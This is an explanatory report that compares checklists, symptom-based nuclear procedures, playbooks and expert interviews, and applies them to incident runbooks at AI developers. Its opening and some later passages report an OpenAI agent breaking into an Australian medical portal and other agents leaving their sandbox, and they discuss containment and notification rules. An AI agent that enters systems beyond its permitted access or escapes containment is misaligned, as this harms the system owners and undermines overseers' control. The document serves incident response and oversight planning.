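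An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian medical services portal on June 18, 2026, but OpenAI didn't discover the intrusion until August 11. The first 54 days of its delay in telling Australia therefore passed before it knew about the intrusion. A 72-hour limit starting at discovery would have run out on August 14, and a 15-day limit on August 26. SB 53 might not have applied, since a single unauthorised entry into a portal doesn't obviously meet its definition. If it had, OpenAI would have reported to an office in California. Neither SB 53 nor the New York law would have sent a report to the Australians whose system the agent had entered, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a company to tell them.

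OpenAI's own rules left this open too. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body when tests showed that a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. Z.ai reported a policy of telling the regulator, and Google DeepMind wrote that it "aims" to share information with governments where this would help safety. The institute's question was about test results, not intrusions, but in August OpenAI was also still writing the protocol for who decides to notify outsiders. OpenAI can act fast without a protocol, since its staff contacted Hugging Face on the day they found Hugging Face's credentials. A runbook could make this normal practice by requiring one named person to notify the owner of any system an agent has entered, within a day.

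## Do written procedures do better than expert judgement?

Laws and safety frameworks that require a written plan assume that the plan helps. Researchers have tested this in medicine, where they can count missed steps and deaths, and have studied it closely in nuclear power. In nearly all of these studies trained people used the procedures, so the studies compare experts who have written procedures with experts who don't. Nobody has shown that the procedures can replace the expert. Written procedures help most in rare emergencies that their writers foresaw, and much less when the situation differs from what the writers expected.

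### Crises in a simulated operating room

Arriaga and colleagues ran the strongest of these tests, a randomised trial published in 2013. Cardiac arrest during an operation happens regularly in a large hospital, but an individual surgeon or nurse may rarely see one, so staff get little practice in responding. The researchers put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated crises. These included severe allergic reactions, air in the bloodstream, and bleeding that led to a failure of the heart's rhythm, according to NEJM Clinician. Each team handled half of its crises with a set of checklists and half from memory. Two independent reviewers scored videos of the simulations, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations*.

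The teams missed 23% of the lifesaving steps when working from memory and 6% when using the checklists. Each team worked both with and without the checklists, and every team did better with them, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the gap.

However, the trial counted steps in a simulation, which can't show whether a real patient would have lived. Also, doctors already knew the right treatment for these crises, so the checklist writers could work out the steps in advance.

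*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the plan for a later study, summarises two similar experiments. In a simulated intensive care unit, staff with a checklist completed nine key items instead of seven. On a simulated surgical ward, the share of critical steps staff missed fell from 33% to 10%.

But a randomised trial in primary care found no significant benefit from checklists. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* notes that the earlier experiments used volunteers in simulators, whereas these staff worked in their own clinics. They used the adrenaline injector incorrectly in 76% of instances, which an instruction to "give adrenaline" would not fix, and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask.

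### The surgical checklist in ordinary hospitals

The World Health Organization (WHO) designed a 19-item checklist for routine use in every surgical operation. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that complications and deaths fell sharply after hospitals introduced it. The WHO estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain began a national programme within weeks of the study.

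*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined what happened when a whole province adopted checklists. It compared three months before the change with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures.

| Outcome | Haynes: before | Haynes: after | Ontario: before | Ontario: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
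| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |

(Haynes and colleagues counted deaths in hospital. The Ontario figures also include deaths at home within 30 days of surgery, and adjust for differences between the patients.)

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but this does not show that the checklist had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which rules out anything like the halving in the WHO study but is consistent with a modest benefit. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 procedures in the later period.

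Part of the difference is that Ontario had fewer deaths to prevent, because about 61% of the procedures were day surgery and a fifth were eye operations. But deaths did not fall significantly even in emergency surgery, where the risk of death was over 4%.

The design of the studies matters too. Haynes and colleagues compared hospitals before and after the change, with no control group, and the staff knew that researchers were watching, which often makes people work more carefully. Journals are also more likely to publish a hospital's success than its failure. Urbach and colleagues had no control group either, but they avoided this selective reporting by including nearly every hospital in the province. They noted that no randomised trial had yet shown that a surgical checklist works. The following year, Haugen and colleagues published a randomised trial from two Norwegian hospitals, which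 found fewer complications with the checklist.

Staff in Ontario may not have used the checklist as fully as hospitals reported, since a nurse can tick every box without anyone in the room stopping to listen. The province published each hospital's rate of use, and after June 2010 the combined reported rate was never below 98%. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought perfect compliance was unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

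Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole surgical checklist for only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed it, and did not fall among other patients. The checklist can't have caused the whole drop, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip it, which raises the death rate among patients without a completed checklist.

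Most of the studies that matched the WHO result combined the checklist with extensive team training. Ontario required no formal team training, which may be why its results were poorer, but 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special programme to introduce the checklist. Unless those programmes were minimal, the lack of training explains only part of the difference.

Some clinicians rejected the Ontario result altogether. In a reply published by Longwoods, a group including people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the method and feared the paper would harm patients. Other critics thought three months was too soon to judge, since staff need time to learn a new routine, but Urbach and colleagues had tried shorter and longer periods and got similar results.

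A 2012 review pooled three before-and-after studies and estimated that the risk of death with a checklist was 57% of the risk without one. The plan for the emergency-manual study calls the evidence for the WHO list "substantial" and "robust". That seems too confident about the size of the benefit, because pooling uncontrolled studies doesn't make up for their lack of controls. The list probably helps when teams use it properly, but nobody has established by how much.

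An AI developer could easily repeat Ontario's mistake by counting completed release checklists. It would learn more by having someone observe a few releases, or by planting a harmless fault to see whether the check finds it.

### Google's threefold claim

Software engineers sometimes quote a much larger effect. Google wrote in the first edition of its handbook on keeping services running that recording best practices in a playbook produces "roughly a 3x improvement in MTTR" (mean time to repair), as quoted in Strömberg's *The anatomy of a great playbook entry*. Ilmo adds in *My notes on the SRE book* that the comparison is with improvisation. So if engineers who improvise need an hour on average, those with a playbook would need about 20 minutes.

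Google published the figure without the data behind it, so readers can't tell how many incidents it covers or whether the two groups had equally difficult faults. Nobody can check it the way they can check Arriaga's trial, though it may be a fair summary of what experienced people saw, and Strömberg says it matches his own experience.

The ratio may also have the same weakness as Microsoft's figures on troubleshooting guides, since people write entries for faults they already understand. Suppose familiar faults take 20 minutes to repair and unfamiliar ones take an hour, with or without a playbook, and only the familiar ones have playbook entries. Repairs with a playbook would then be three times as fast as those without, even though the playbooks did not speed them up.

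Faster repair also doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice a fault. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, restoring the earlier version took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days, most of which went on noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Cutting the restoration to eight hours would have saved only 16 hours. Faster repair therefore matters most for faults that set off an alarm at once.

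The figure is also old. Google has announced a completely rewritten edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* that covers changes over the past decade, including the effects of AI. A ratio from the services of ten years ago may not hold when the failure is a language model giving slightly worse answers.

### From naming the accident to reading the symptoms

All of these tests assume that staff know which checklist to use. That assumption failed badly in nuclear power. Before 1979, American plants had a separate emergency procedure for each kind of accident, so a crew had to identify the accident before it could choose a procedure.

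On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting water escape from the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. The water level in the pressuriser was high, which they had been trained to read as too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was actually losing water, and part of the core melted.

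A crew that has misread an accident can follow the wrong procedure perfectly. Two faults at once cause a similar problem, since the procedure for each may not allow for the other. After Three Mile Island, American plants therefore rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, so that operators could protect the reactor before they knew what had gone wrong. The operators check and respond to measurements such as pressure, temperature and water level. They also watch a short list of critical safety functions, such as keeping the core cool, and restore any that is failing.

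A response that suits many possible faults may be slower or rougher than the best response to the actual fault, but it is still worth using when delay is dangerous and diagnosis is difficult.

AI developers can write runbook entries that require a diagnosis, such as one beginning "if the latest release has caused garbled answers", and entries that don't, such as one beginning "if an agent has moved beyond its own sandbox, cut its network access". Under the second kind of rule, the alert at OpenAI on June 27 would have been enough to stop the run, whatever the explanation.

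Nuclear engineers have a big advantage over AI developers because they know from physics which few things they must protect and have gauges for them. An AI developer can measure network traffic, stolen credentials and failed requests reasonably well, but has no comparable gauge for whether a model has become less honest or less careful. Procedures based on symptoms will therefore probably work better for containment than for faults in a model's answers.

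### Crews in emergencies that the text did not fit

Symptom-based procedures are so detailed that some people thought operators only had to read and follow them. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested this in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, using training simulators at two plants. Up to 11 crews at each plant, usually of four or five people, went through two difficult emergencies. The researchers videotaped the crews and analysed 38 performances for moments when they had to work something out for themselves.

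In one emergency, cooling water leaked from the reactor's main circuit into a neighbouring system. The first plant's procedure required crews to find and isolate the leak but didn't explain how. The second plant had a procedure for exactly this accident, but other procedures did not always direct crews to it, and it didn't cover a further leak into another system. Most crews used diagrams and alarm printouts to search for the leaks. They also had to keep working through the official steps to reach the ones for cooling and depressurising the reactor. Doing both at once was among the hardest parts of the exercise.

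In the other emergency, the plant lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, and a relief valve on the pressuriser leaked. The same sort of valve had stuck open at Three Mile Island. The procedures didn't help the crews find the leak. The crews were already cooling the plant deliberately, so they had to notice that the cooling didn't explain everything they saw, and most of them did.

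At the second plant, the crews restored the water supply and returned to the procedure they had been using before. Some of its steps would have cut the supply off again. Most crews saw this and skipped those steps. The people who wrote the procedure had foreseen the conflict in a background document and left the decision to the operators.

Crews also made mistakes when they had to use their judgement. At the first plant, a note in the procedure let crews start a safety system by hand if conditions got worse. Starting it would have dealt with the effects of the leak but might have delayed the return of cooling. Most crews didn't realise that the choice was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing one risk against the other. Most waited until conditions were bad enough for a more explicit instruction to apply. At the second plant, two crews with a leaking valve at first thought their own cooling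 of the plant had caused the symptoms, and decided not to start the safety system. In every scenario, at least one crew had trouble finding the source of the problem.

Roth and colleagues conclude that procedures have greatly reduced, but not removed, the need to invent a diagnosis and a response during an emergency. The evidence supports this, though the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the study doesn't show how often real emergencies go beyond the procedures. Every crew also had procedures, so it doesn't show that skilled operators could have managed on judgement alone.

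This evidence casts doubt on the common solution of adding a page for every case the text missed. The second plant had the right page, but some of its crews couldn't get to it. More pages mean more links between them and more chances to end up in the wrong place. Some crews noticed that they were in an unproductive loop and found another path through the procedures, which they could do only because they understood what the steps were for.

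### Two views of what a rule is for

Managers and operators often disagree about what such cases mean. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two models of how rules work. In the first, experts at the top work out the one best way to do a job and impose it on the people who do it. The rules are fixed and complete, and managers should suppress violations. In the second, the operators are the experts. They build rules from experience and adapt them to each situation, and this ability to adapt is a large part of being good at the job.

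Commercial aviation is the usual example in favour of following written procedures. A study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, replies that such a study looks only at accidents, and that uneventful flights may contain just as many departures. This is a fair objection, because if crews departed from procedure on 60% of all flights, about 60% of the flights that crashed would show a departure even if departures were harmless. To show that departures are dangerous, researchers would have to find that they are less common on safe flights.

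Dekker's best example for the second model is aircraft maintenance. Mechanics may have half an hour to prepare a plane with several faults for its next flight, without the right tools or parts. Their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite these constraints. Workers who want to put pressure on an employer without striking can follow every rule, which slows or stops the work.

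He also cites US aircraft carriers, which had a remarkable safety record although their crews wrote little of the work down. That example is less convincing for a small on-call team, because a carrier's crew practises together constantly, and this practice may account for much of its safety.

Defenders of strict rules can answer that local habits go untested. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed 12 members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations in which its goals conflicted. Staff had developed routines to cope. For example, the paperwork for using a training area took at least two weeks, so they condensed it to a single page. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had tested these routines for new risks, or that other units had learned of them. The single-page version was probably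 harmless and broke no rule. With other shortcuts, each success makes the next departure from the rule look small, until people no longer notice how far they have moved from it.

The squadron kept some routines out of sight because its superiors expected strict compliance. Defenders of expert judgement can argue that stricter enforcement would have hidden more of them, and nobody can test a routine they don't know about. But the researchers picked this squadron because it seemed good at finding such solutions, so we can't tell from it how well adaptation works elsewhere.

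Dekker thinks that under both models, people blame operators for being rigid if they follow a procedure that doesn't fit, and for breaking the rules if they depart from it and things go wrong. His main case is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Canada, in 1998, after smoke entered the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel, while the captain wanted to go through the checklists for smoke and fire. All 229 people on board died. The crash illustrates the conflict well but is weak evidence for either pilot's approach, because Canada's accident investigators later concluded that the fire spread too fast for the crew to have landed safely even with the quickest possible descent.

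Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team meets 100 unusual situations and the runbook is wrong for 10 of them. A strict team departs from the runbook in only two of those 10 and never when it is right, so it follows bad instructions eight times. A more relaxed team departs from it in eight of the 10, but also in 15 of the 90 situations where it was right, so it follows bad instructions twice and ignores good ones 15 times. The relaxed team does better only if following a bad instruction does more than two and a half times as much harm as ignoring a good one. A manager who demands more obedience or more initiative reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

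To make fewer errors of both kinds, staff have to get better at telling the situations apart. Dekker wants organisations to train this skill, and to find out why practice differs from written procedures before they try to close the gap. He admits that nobody quite knows how to teach the skill. One concrete proposal, from an airline researcher, is to train pilots to know which tasks to drop first when they are overloaded. An AI developer could similarly tell its on-call staff that during a suspected breakout they may ignore routine alerts and status reports, but must keep the logs.

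Hale and Borys want to combine the models. They propose that the people who will use the rules help write them, and discuss them regularly with their supervisors to keep them up to date. This is sensible, but it needs a limit, because some rules are meant to override the judgement of the person on duty. If OpenAI's on-call staff could adapt the 30-minute rule whenever they felt an alert was harmless, the rule would have very little effect.

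### When each works better

The table below is a judgement based on these studies. No experiment has varied all five conditions.

| Condition | Written steps do better when | Judgement does better when |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Others have met the fault before, but the person on duty rarely has | The person on duty handles it often and knows its variants |
| Time pressure | The right entry is short and within reach | Finding or finishing the steps takes longer than the danger allows |
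| Reversibility | Staff can easily undo the action, so they can take it before they understand the fault | The action is permanent |
| Novelty | The writers knew the fault and its remedy | The symptoms match no entry, or several |
| Speed of change | The system is still the one the writers described | The system has changed since the last review |

Arriaga's trial supports the entry for frequency, and Roth and colleagues support the entry for novelty. The entry for reversibility is based mostly on reasoning. Staff can undo a pause, but not the deletion of weights or the wiping of a server. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July 2026, it also destroyed the agents' message board, which investigators could have used. A runbook can still list a permanent action, but it should require a second person to confirm it.

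Time pressure can favour either written procedures or expert judgement. Stress makes steps harder to remember, which is a reason to write them down, but a long document takes time to read. Strömberg advises writing for someone on call for the first time who is paged at three in the morning about a system they barely understand. He would leave out everything this person doesn't need, partly because somebody has to keep the document current.

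Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software, suggests that engineers thinking of departing from a playbook consider factors such as how new the problem is, how complete the playbooks are, how many engineers agree, and whether there will be early signs of success or failure. An engineer working alone should be slower to depart from the playbook. This is a vendor's opinion without data, but the point about early signs is a good one. Trying a fix carries little risk if a graph will show within two minutes that it was wrong, but if nobody would know for a week, it is safer to follow the playbook or wake a colleague.

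No set of written procedures will cover every incident. In a Google podcast, engineers recalled an incident complicated by problems at their new London office, and agreed that there had probably been no playbook for it.

### Runbooks for systems that no longer exist

The evidence from surgery applies fairly well to familiar faults in AI services. Rolling back a release that returns error messages resembles a simulated crisis in an operating room. In both cases the steps are known, the person on duty is under stress and may not have done it for months, and leaving out a step can do harm. The evidence is a poor guide to new behaviour by agents, because nobody yet knows the right response.

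Runbooks can also go out of date, even for familiar faults, because a model service may have changed since last month, while a patient's heart still works as it did when someone wrote the checklist. An entry may name a dashboard that the company has replaced or a command that now needs another permission.

Suppose an entry depends on 10 such details, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any month. If nobody updates the entry, the chance that all 10 are still right after *m* months is 0.98^(10*m*), which is 82% after one month, 30% after six and 9% after a year. If each detail had only a 0.1% chance of changing, as it might in an old power plant, the entry would have an 89% chance of being right after a year. These rates are invented, and real changes tend to come in clumps, but the example shows why a yearly review could be enough for a plant and much too infrequent for an AI company.

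In an outdated runbook, a command that still works but now does something else is worse than one that no longer exists, which produces an error and delays the engineer by a few minutes. An engineer can follow the instruction "restore the previous version" exactly, see no error message, and bring back a version that staff had withdrawn as unsafe. The outdated changes that OpenAI's software ran in March 2026 did harm in much the same way.

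A stale step is easier to notice if the writer includes the expected result, such as "the list shows three clusters". If the list shows five, the engineer knows that the system has changed and can stop before doing anything permanent. Software can regularly check that the links, names and commands in a runbook still work. It has more difficulty checking whether the response is still right, or whether a threshold set for last year's traffic makes sense for this year's.

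Experts' knowledge also goes out of date, which weakens the case for relying on it over written procedures. An engineer who knows that a certain alarm can usually be ignored learned this on an earlier version of the system. Dekker notes that after new technology arrives, people can take a long time to settle into a stable way of working, which will probably differ from the written rules. Staff who get a new version of a model every few months may never settle into one. They can at least check the date on a runbook, which they can't do with a colleague's confident advice.

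Google's practice of updating an entry whenever its alert goes off keeps the entries for common alerts up to date, but not those for rare alerts, which Arriaga's results suggest staff need most. A developer could therefore start its drills with the emergency entries that nobody has used since the last big change to the system.

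## How is expert knowledge captured?

Judging by experiments with surgeons, a developer's best engineers would unknowingly leave out about half of what they do when writing a runbook. Researchers have therefore developed ways of questioning and watching experts, known together as cognitive task analysis, and have tested whether learners do better with the results.

### What experts leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes an experiment at the University of Southern California. Researchers filmed three experienced surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers then compared the lessons with a reference list of 46 items. On average, the surgeons left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the medical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to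 carry out an action only 13% of the time.

The usual explanation is that years of practice make a skill automatic, so experts stop noticing many of the steps. Decisions may be especially easy to miss because an experienced person often sees only one sensible option and doesn't notice making a choice. An engineer who always glances at last week's traffic before rolling back a release may not think of that as a step, and a colleague following the engineer's written instructions will skip it.

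The researchers also interviewed the three surgeons, who covered 44% of the list in an unprompted description and 66% after specific questions. A third of the list was still missing, which is a good reason to interview more than one expert.

Three surgeons are a very small sample. The reference list also came from interviews of the same kind, so the comparison is fair only if everything such interviews turn up belongs in a lesson. Some of the missing items may have been things any surgical trainee knows. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found a similar gap among trauma surgeons, who left out nearly 70% of the decisions when they described a procedure from memory. Only one of their ten surgeons had a full interview, so the study is better evidence that experts leave out decisions than that interviews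 recover them.

In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (2011), Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical trainees to either the usual lesson on cricothyrotomy or one based on interviews with six trauma surgeons. The learners then performed the operation on a model and were scored by surgeons who did not know which lesson each had taken. Those given the interview-based lesson averaged 17.75 points out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the others.

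A knowledge test showed no clear difference between the groups, so the benefit was in carrying out the steps. When the learners rated their own confidence, the groups differed most on knowing when *not* to operate (9.0 against 5.1 out of 10), which a plain list of steps easily leaves out. However, the group sizes given for these ratings don't match those in the rest of the paper. A bigger weakness is that one of the interviewed surgeons taught the new lesson and may have taught it better for reasons unrelated to the materials.

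*Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants. Surgical trainees who learned from materials based on cognitive task analysis scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge than conventionally taught trainees, and 2.06 higher on technical performance. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 2.06 puts the average trainee who used these materials above 98% of the comparison group. It is hard to believe that a change in teaching materials could have such a large effect, and small trials like these tend to exaggerate effects. Edwards and colleagues also had some concern about bias, and only one of the 12 studies measured results in real patients.

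Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's 2013 meta-analysis covered several fields, so it is probably a better guide outside medicine. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that the meta-analysis found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations. On the same assumption, the average learner would do better than about 81% of the comparison group, which is still a large improvement.

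The benefit may depend on the learner's existing skills. In two of the studies that Edwards and colleagues reviewed, medical students did no better with the new materials, perhaps because they lacked the basic skills needed to use the expert's advice. A developer should therefore expect captured knowledge to help a competent engineer who is new to a service more than someone who is new to the work. None of these studies tested a runbook or an AI service.

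### Ways of drawing it out

Gary Klein and colleagues published the **critical decision method** in 1989. As *BC Protocol* (2026) summarises it, the method uses interviews about past events to reconstruct how experts reasoned under pressure. The interviewer and the expert choose a real incident in which experience made a difference, and the expert tells the whole story without interruption. Together they put the events on a timeline and look for decision points, where somebody else might have acted differently. For each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what they expected to happen next, what else they considered and why they rejected it, and what a new colleague would have missed. Because the questions are about a specific incident, the expert can't easily answer by describing the textbook procedure.

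Crandall and colleagues used this method with nurses in neonatal intensive care. Experienced nurses could often sense that a premature baby had an infection before lab tests confirmed it, but at first they attributed this to intuition. The interviews produced a list of specific signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature of the time.

**Applied cognitive task analysis** is a lighter method, made up of three interviews, that people without research training can use. In the task diagram interview, the expert divides the job into a few broad steps and marks those that need judgement. In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for examples of typical expert skills, such as noticing a faint signal or knowing when an instrument is wrong. An interviewer might start by asking an on-call engineer, "Which dashboard do you distrust?" In the simulation interview, the expert works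 through an invented case and explains what they would do and where a novice would go wrong. *From Junior to Senior* (2026) used these interviews with software engineers, who broke down tasks such as debugging. The researchers used the engineers' own ratings to decide which task was best at bringing out unwritten knowledge, a sensible approach when experts have little time.

An expert who is **thinking aloud** says whatever comes to mind while doing the job. This captures small checks that the expert would forget an hour later. Most engineers couldn't do it during a serious outage, but they could during a routine release or while replaying the records of an old incident.

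An observer **shadowing** an expert sits beside them for a shift, notes everything they look at, and asks about it in a quiet moment. The observer can notice habits so automatic that the expert would never mention them in an interview, such as opening the same graph before every decision.

**Mining chat logs and postmortems** uses records that staff have already made. A reader goes through the messages from past incidents and marks each place where one person asked a question and another answered from memory. Each answer is a candidate for a runbook line. Chat logs also preserve wrong guesses, which postmortems often omit. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (2026) tests whether language models can estimate from Slack messages what each employee knows, which could help an interviewer decide whom to see first.

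The costs in this table are rough estimates for a small on-call team, because no study has measured them there.

| Method | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision method | About two hours with the expert for each incident, and a day to write it up | Memory, which people unconsciously rearrange once they know how the incident ended |
| Applied cognitive task analysis | Half a day with the expert | Faults that nobody thought to put in the invented case |
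| Thinking aloud | The length of the task, plus transcription | Steps too quick to put into words; talking may also change how the expert works |
| Shadowing | A whole shift of the observer's time | The reasons behind what the expert does, and faults that don't occur that day |
| Mining logs and postmortems | Hours of reading, but almost none of the expert's time | Phone calls, and anything people thought but didn't type |

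*Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* suggests that, for a thorough analysis, surgical teams typically interview more than 15 experts over three to six months. An AI service may change several times in that period, so interviewing two experts in an afternoon would often be better. Guides such as *Protocols for CTA* include sample forms and instructions, so the interviewer doesn't have to invent the questions.

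The methods miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. The interviewer can use the logs to find incidents that depended on one person's judgement, and spend the expert's two hours on one of those.

The experts also have to want to take part. According to *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026), employees' expertise now builds up in the prompts, memory and logs of their AI assistants. When an employee leaves, the organisation keeps this expertise in usable form and the employee loses access to it. An engineer who expects that might well write less in the team's chat, or tell an interviewer only the obvious. The paper recommends recording who contributed what as it is written, and agreeing on an exit procedure in advance.

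### An engineer who thinks the answers are too long

In this invented example, a developer changes the system prompt of its chat model. The next day, an experienced engineer reads some sample answers and says the model has become long-winded. The dashboard shows that the average answer has grown by less than 4%, which is within the normal range, so a colleague suspects the engineer is imagining it. An interviewer then uses the critical decision method to go back over the morning with the engineer.

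| Probe | What the interviewer learns |
|---|---|
| When did you first think something was wrong? | At about the sixth sample, when a question about time zones got an answer that filled the screen |
| What were you looking at? | Only short questions, because long ones always get long answers |
| What else did you notice? | Headings on answers that needed one sentence, and more users asking for a shorter version |
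| What were you comparing it with? | The same day last week, since people ask different things at weekends |
| What else could have explained it? | A new feature that attracts different questions, but there had been no such launch |
| What would have made you leave it alone? | A release note saying that the team wanted longer answers |
| What would a new colleague have done? | Looked at the average and closed the ticket, or told the model to be brief |

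The answer about short questions explains why the dashboard missed the change. Suppose 40% of questions are short and their answers used to average 60 words, while answers to the rest average 400. The overall average was 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 400 = 264 words. If answers to short questions grow by 40%, to 84 words, the overall average rises only to about 274. The engineer had been looking at short questions, where the change was large, but had never told anyone else to do the same.

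The team still needs a threshold. The engineer can't supply one, because people who notice that something is too long don't usually have a percentage in mind. So the interviewer checks the last three months of data. A rise of 20% in answers to short questions would have set off nine alerts, eight of them harmless. A rise of 30% would have set off two, including the only real fault. The team chooses 30% and writes this entry:

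For example, a runbook entry can cover answers that become too long after a prompt change. It applies when, within 48 hours of a change to the system prompt, answers to questions of under 20 words are on average at least 30% longer than at the same time a week earlier, for two hours in a row. The operator reads 20 of these answers and restores the previous prompt if most could lose half their length without losing information. If the release note says that longer answers are intended, or the previous prompt is on the list of versions not to restore, the operator instead leaves the new prompt in place and calls the model owner. The entry also prohibits adding a word limit to the prompt as a quick fix.

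The last line comes from the probe about new colleagues, who would naturally try a word limit. In April 2026, Anthropic's word limits made Claude perform slightly worse.

Somebody still has to judge whether an answer could be half as long, but most engineers can do that once they know which answers to read. The entry also covers only one fault. If the next prompt change makes the model curt or oddly formal, this trigger won't fire, but the interviewed engineer would probably notice. The most useful result of the interview may therefore be the engineer's habit of reading answers to short questions the day after a change. The team could make that a routine check for whoever is on duty.

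### From a draft to an entry that works

To build their lesson, Campbell and colleagues interviewed each surgeon separately, wrote up the interview and sent it back for correction. They then merged the six accounts into one document, which they sent to all the surgeons for another review. Separate interviews keep a senior expert from settling every question before the others have spoken. Disagreements between the accounts show where a procedure depends on circumstances.

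Expert reviewers, however, fill in a missing step as automatically as the author did. Someone who did not write the runbook should therefore try the draft on a test system while the author watches silently. In the invented example, this person might discover that the dashboard counts tokens rather than words, and might ask whether the 48 hours run from the start or the end of the rollout. Every question or mistake shows the author something to correct. Another newcomer should then try the corrected version, because the first one has already learned what the draft left out.

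The finished entry needs a review date and should be reviewed sooner if the model changes. After each incident, the owner should also check whether the trigger fired, whether staff found and followed the entry, and where they departed from it. A departure that worked may belong in the entry as another exception. The owner should also delete steps that no longer help, because a team that adds to entries after every incident and never cuts them will end up with the long documents that Rees complained about.

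### What people learn from each other

Even a careful capture cycle has limits. In the early 1970s, Harry Collins found some of them when he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser from Canada. Scientists had published descriptions of it, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from written sources alone. The successful builders had all been in touch with someone who had already built a working laser. Talking to a go-between who knew the literature but had never built one was not enough.

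The builders passed on some knowledge they did not know they had. One electrical lead had to be short for the laser to work, and some builders had happened to keep it short without realising that its length mattered. An interviewer could not have learned this by asking them for the important steps, but a visitor who copied the layout of a working laser would have got the length right.

Such knowledge can sometimes be written down. Once somebody discovers that the lead has to be short, the instruction takes one line. Collins also studied a few laboratories working on a new device, and written instructions usually improve as a technology matures. His study is most relevant to equally new work, which includes much of what happens at an AI developer.

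Hugging Face wrote down much of this kind of work in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes in more than 200 pages how the company trained SmolLM3, a small language model with about three billion weights. Research papers usually present a training run as a series of good decisions, but the playbook also covers the failures. About one trillion tokens into a run of 11 trillion, the team noticed that the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The cause was a mistake in how the software set the initial weights. It had split each layer between processors but used the same random seed on every processor, so parts of the model that should have started out different were the same. The team fixed the mistake and restarted the run from the beginning.

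Another team can copy from this account the check on random seeds and the comparison of each checkpoint with an earlier model at the same stage. It is harder to learn from the text how to tell a fault from noise when a result is disappointing, or how much evidence justifies throwing away a trillion tokens of training. Engineers at a frontier laboratory also work at a much larger scale, where other things break. Nobody seems to have tested whether teams that read the playbook make fewer mistakes.

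Paired shifts can pass on some of this judgement. A newcomer first watches an experienced engineer, and later makes the decisions while the expert steps in only if necessary. Suppose the newcomer is about to roll back a release and the expert says, "Wait for the second region." The newcomer learns a rule just when it applies, and the expert may not have realised until then that they were following one. One of them should write it down before the shift ends. Paired shifts also pass on bad habits, such as ignoring an alarm that used to be unreliable, so newcomers should work with more than one expert.

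People learn little about emergencies by shadowing a quiet shift. If a fault occurs at random, once every 13 weeks on average, somebody who shadows for two weeks has only about a 14% chance of seeing it. Incident drills let people practice handling faults they may not see while shadowing. The person running the drill chooses a fault and reveals only what the team's screens would show, so the participants have to decide what to look at, whom to call and when they know enough to act. They also get practice in being unsure while colleagues wait for a decision, which they can't get from reading an instruction to pause a run if they can't rule out a breakout.

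Participants probably learn much of this in the discussion afterwards. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled the research on such discussions and found that they improved performance by about a quarter on average. The studies come from fields such as medicine, aviation and the armed forces, so the figure may not carry over exactly. Still, a debrief after a drill takes perhaps half an hour, and it is a good time to ask the questions of the critical decision method because everyone's memory is fresh.

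### Language models as interviewers

Interviewers are expensive, so several groups have tested whether a language model can conduct the interviews. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that questions one employee after another to learn what a company's data table means. After each answer, it rewrites its description of the table, grades it, looks for gaps and decides whom to ask next. In 864 simulated companies, it recovered the full description 94.9% of the time, and it could do so without reaching the one specialist who knew everything at the start.

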